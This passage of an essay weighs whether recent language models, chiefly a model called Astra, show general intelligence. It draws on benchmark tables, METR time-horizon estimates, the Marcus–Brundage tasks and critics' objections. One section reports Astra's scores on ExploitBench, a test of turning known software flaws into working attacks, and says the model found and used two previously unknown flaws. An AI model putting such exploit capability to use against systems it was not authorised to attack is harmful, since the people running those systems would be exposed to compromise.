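Other critics deny that behaviour could ever be enough to establish intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a look-up table like Ned Block's wouldn't be intelligent, however good its answers. He also pointed out that a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop where somebody has worked hard to make convincing imitations. In the same way, fluent writing from a language model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same writing from a person, because the model learned from human writing. Tech Policy Press similarly accuses the AI industry of using language "to forge the evidence" of thought.

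Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, adds that people infer intelligence in one another because they have no other explanation for what they see, but do have one for a language model, which engineers built to predict the next fragment of text. This argument seems too strong, because it would also imply that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. "It predicts text" also describes what the model was trained to do and explains little about how it does so. Bergen says of the models' success, "we do not understand why we were successful."

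These objections matter most to someone asking whether a machine understands. If general intelligence means competence across a wide range of tasks, a machine could have it by any mechanism. But Maudlin's point about evidence still applies under that definition. When a person passes a law exam, the examiner can assume many abilities that the exam didn't cover, because people who have the tested abilities usually have the others too. With a machine, the examiner would need to check each of those other abilities. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves accept that models which passed such exams weren't qualified to be lawyers.

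*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the Nature article, describes human-level intelligence as a set of interrelated abilities, so that current systems have it in one sense but not in another. Their results on different kinds of work can show which senses these are.

### Astra at work

OpenAI published these results when it released Astra in September. GPT-5.6 Sol was its previous leading model.

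| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Chores in desktop software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks carried out by operating a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

This order would be astonishing in a person. Anyone who could solve nearly all the FrontierMath problems could presumably learn to update customer records, but we can't infer the same about Astra from its mathematics score. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so Astra can't have fully completed more than 72.6% of the chores and probably completed fewer.

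The lower scores don't show that Astra is worse than people at this work, because OpenAI lists no human results beside them. They are also poor evidence of a permanent limit, because some rose sharply between two models. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, and on a test of transcribing printed string quartets, where 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84.

Scores like these measure a model together with its software. In OpenAI's coding program, Codex, Astra can keep notes when a long job no longer fits in its memory, and can search earlier parts of the job for details the notes left out. A user who sees it remember a requirement from the previous day can't tell how much of this is due to the model and how much to the software. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) uses this problem to object to the whole debate,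 asking what "it" people are calling intelligent. The objection seems too strong, since an employer can sensibly ask what the model and software can do together.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI also keeps records of how its own researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish a task without help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

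This is better evidence about ordinary work than most benchmarks offer, because the researchers wanted the results of the tasks. It also shows that an average success rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. If monitoring and serving code were the only two kinds of task, the same agents would succeed 68% of the time when four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring, but 36% when four-fifths were serving code.

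The researchers choose that mixture. Someone who has seen an agent write bad serving code may stop asking it to write any, which raises the average although the agent hasn't improved. As agents get better, researchers may also trust them with harder jobs, which lowers the average. The doubling since March is therefore good evidence that the agents became more useful, but an uncertain measure of how much their abilities improved. The figures also don't cover tasks that nobody thought of giving to an agent.

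People still decided what to work on. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that people "set our research priorities" and judge which results to pursue. It also reported that more than half of the successful tasks that agents worked on for four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A manager wouldn't call an employee incompetent for asking one question in a day's work, so an intervention that only answered a question is weaker evidence against an agent's competence than one that saved a failing task.

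### How reliable is reliable enough?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. In November 2025, METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success. The length of task the model could do therefore depended heavily on how often its user could tolerate failure.

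METR fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.58. Extending the same curve gives a horizon of around 7 minutes for 90% success and 2 minutes for 95%, and many jobs require at least that much reliability. Both horizons are rough because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

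The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress appears. Early in 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. Opus 4.5's time was almost five times as long at 50% success, but less than twice as long at 80%. A comparison of only two models can't establish that progress is generally slower at higher success rates.

These models are now old, and newer ones are harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought this was much too conservative.

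A success rate of 50% can mean that a model fails at random on half its attempts, or that it always completes half the tasks and never the others. The second is much easier for users to handle, because they can learn which tasks to do themselves. Some evidence comes from SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If its failures had been random, it would have solved about 96% within four. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it failed all four times. Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so it failed very few tasks all four times.

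People show both patterns too, since they are also unreliable on long tasks. A fair comparison would need people's success rates under the same conditions and a record of how long it takes someone to notice and fix each kind of failure.

### Could any benchmark count?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have long argued that AGI is mathematically impossible, which would make every score in the previous pages irrelevant. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they base this argument on non-ergodic processes, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens in a single case over time. In their example, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a gambler's money by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds,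 the average is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical gambler has about 0.5% of the original stake left.

Landgrebe and Smith think that human life is non-ergodic in a very complicated way, so no collection of past data is an adequate sample of what will come next. A benchmark is also a fixed sample, so a high score on it can't guarantee success when conditions change, but that is no reason to expect failure. People have no such guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds well to new situations without preparation. The evidence for this is that we have seen people do it, and the same kind of evidence ought to count for a machine.

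Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of particular benchmarks is more persuasive. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. It also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith count both findings against the test. However, only the memorised solutions make models look better than they are, because some of the flawed problems rejected correct programs and so lowered scores.

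Landgrebe and Smith don't reject all benchmarks. They accept that bad tests are no evidence against AGI, and they predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training. Astra had taken a similar test about a month before they published. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a version from flaws discovered in the previous three months, and Astra's score fell to 39%.

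The fall in score supports the warning about old test material, although the newer flaws may also have been harder. Astra's other results are evidence against the prediction. On the new version, where the material was new to both models, it scored seven times as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 5.5%. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, and achieved a nearly full score on ARC Prize's private games. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the new material still resembled the old, but they would then need to say how different a task must be. Their own wording refers to sequences of text "absent from their training material", which describes almost any long question from a user.

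### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up their ten tasks in December 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Two tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to discuss the plot and the characters' motives. Three are to write short biographies and legal briefs with nothing invented, and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert. Another is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and another is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are to produce books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human help.

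Nobody appears to have published an assessment of Astra on all ten tasks. Converting proofs is the task most likely to have been met, since Astra formalised and verified the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The video-game task is partly met, because the best models quickly learn unfamiliar games that wait for each move, but models have done badly at games that keep running. For legal briefs, OpenAI quotes a customer, the legal software company Harvey, as saying that Astra notices unsupported assumptions. This is encouraging, but a customer's praise on a launch page can't establish that the model never invents a case.

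Marcus and Brundage's code task requires a system to write bug-free programs "reliably" but sets no percentage, so whether a system passes depends heavily on how that word is read. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE, two of the coding tests OpenAI reports, and neither result suggests that a user could skip checking its work.

Their threshold of eight tasks is also higher than it sounds, because only seven of the ten can be done without prize-winning work. A system that managed all seven would still need to produce a great book, screenplay or discovery. Astra can't be credited with the Navier–Stokes proof, an obvious candidate for the discovery even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, because a stronger internal model produced it. Most people would fail at least three of the tasks, so falling short of eight can't show that a system is less general than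 a person.

### What critics still find missing

Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that the models depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work, and that they struggle over long periods. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier made a related criticism, giving GPT-5 no marks for storing new memories. The best evidence that this is changing comes from the card game Earthborne Rangers, where several late-2026 models improved over ten games. Astra can also find things in very long records. It scored 96.3% at picking out the right one of eight similar passages in texts of between half a million and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for Sol. But learning a job takes more than finding old instructions. An employee also gets better at the work over months, and ten games are too few to show that a model would.

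Joscha Bach complains that the systems can't learn well without training on the entire internet. Chen, Belkin and colleagues don't deny that the systems need more data than people do. Their example of a chess master is a good reply when judging what a finished model can do, but not when the model still has to learn a job for which little data exists. Astra learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people, so at least for tasks of that kind, the systems need large amounts of data mainly in their initial training.

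A related suggestion on Leiter Reports is to compare machines with people who use the same energy and space. Current agents would do badly in that comparison. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. The comparison would be a good measure of efficiency but not of intelligence, since a person who is expensive to employ can still be intelligent.

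Physical skill is the clearest gap. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded in 2023 that manual labour was still a major challenge for AI. The AGI Society lists tests of robots and self-driving cars, but no single model like Astra has results on them. Waymo has published comparisons of its cars' crash rates with human drivers', but its cars use a separate, specialised system. Landgrebe and Smith go further and claim that suitable training data for practical skills could never exist. DeepMind's Gato learned to stack blocks from recordings of a robot arm, so the claim is false for at least some practical skills.

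How much this gap matters depends on why a body is supposed to be necessary. Conner suggests that the real requirement is getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. An agent that operates a desktop computer does this whenever it sees an error message and tries something else. It still can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and anyone who thinks general intelligence includes such chores has good reason to say that Astra lacks it.

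Ben Goertzel thinks current systems lack a creative spark. Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise the same doubt about mathematics, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that early AI solutions to open problems came mostly from searching and recombining existing techniques. Later results make this doubt harder to maintain. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. For unusually large gaps between primes, Astra also improved part of a bound that had stood for more than 80 years. These proofs may still recombine known ideas, but so do most proofs by people, and specialists already had strong reasons to look for such improvements themselves.

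The evidence for general intelligence is weaker on tasks where no one can check an idea quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which may be why these abilities have lagged behind mathematics and coding. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their 2023 claim to tasks with measurable results, and much of people's work, such as choosing which problem to spend the next year on, falls outside that limit.
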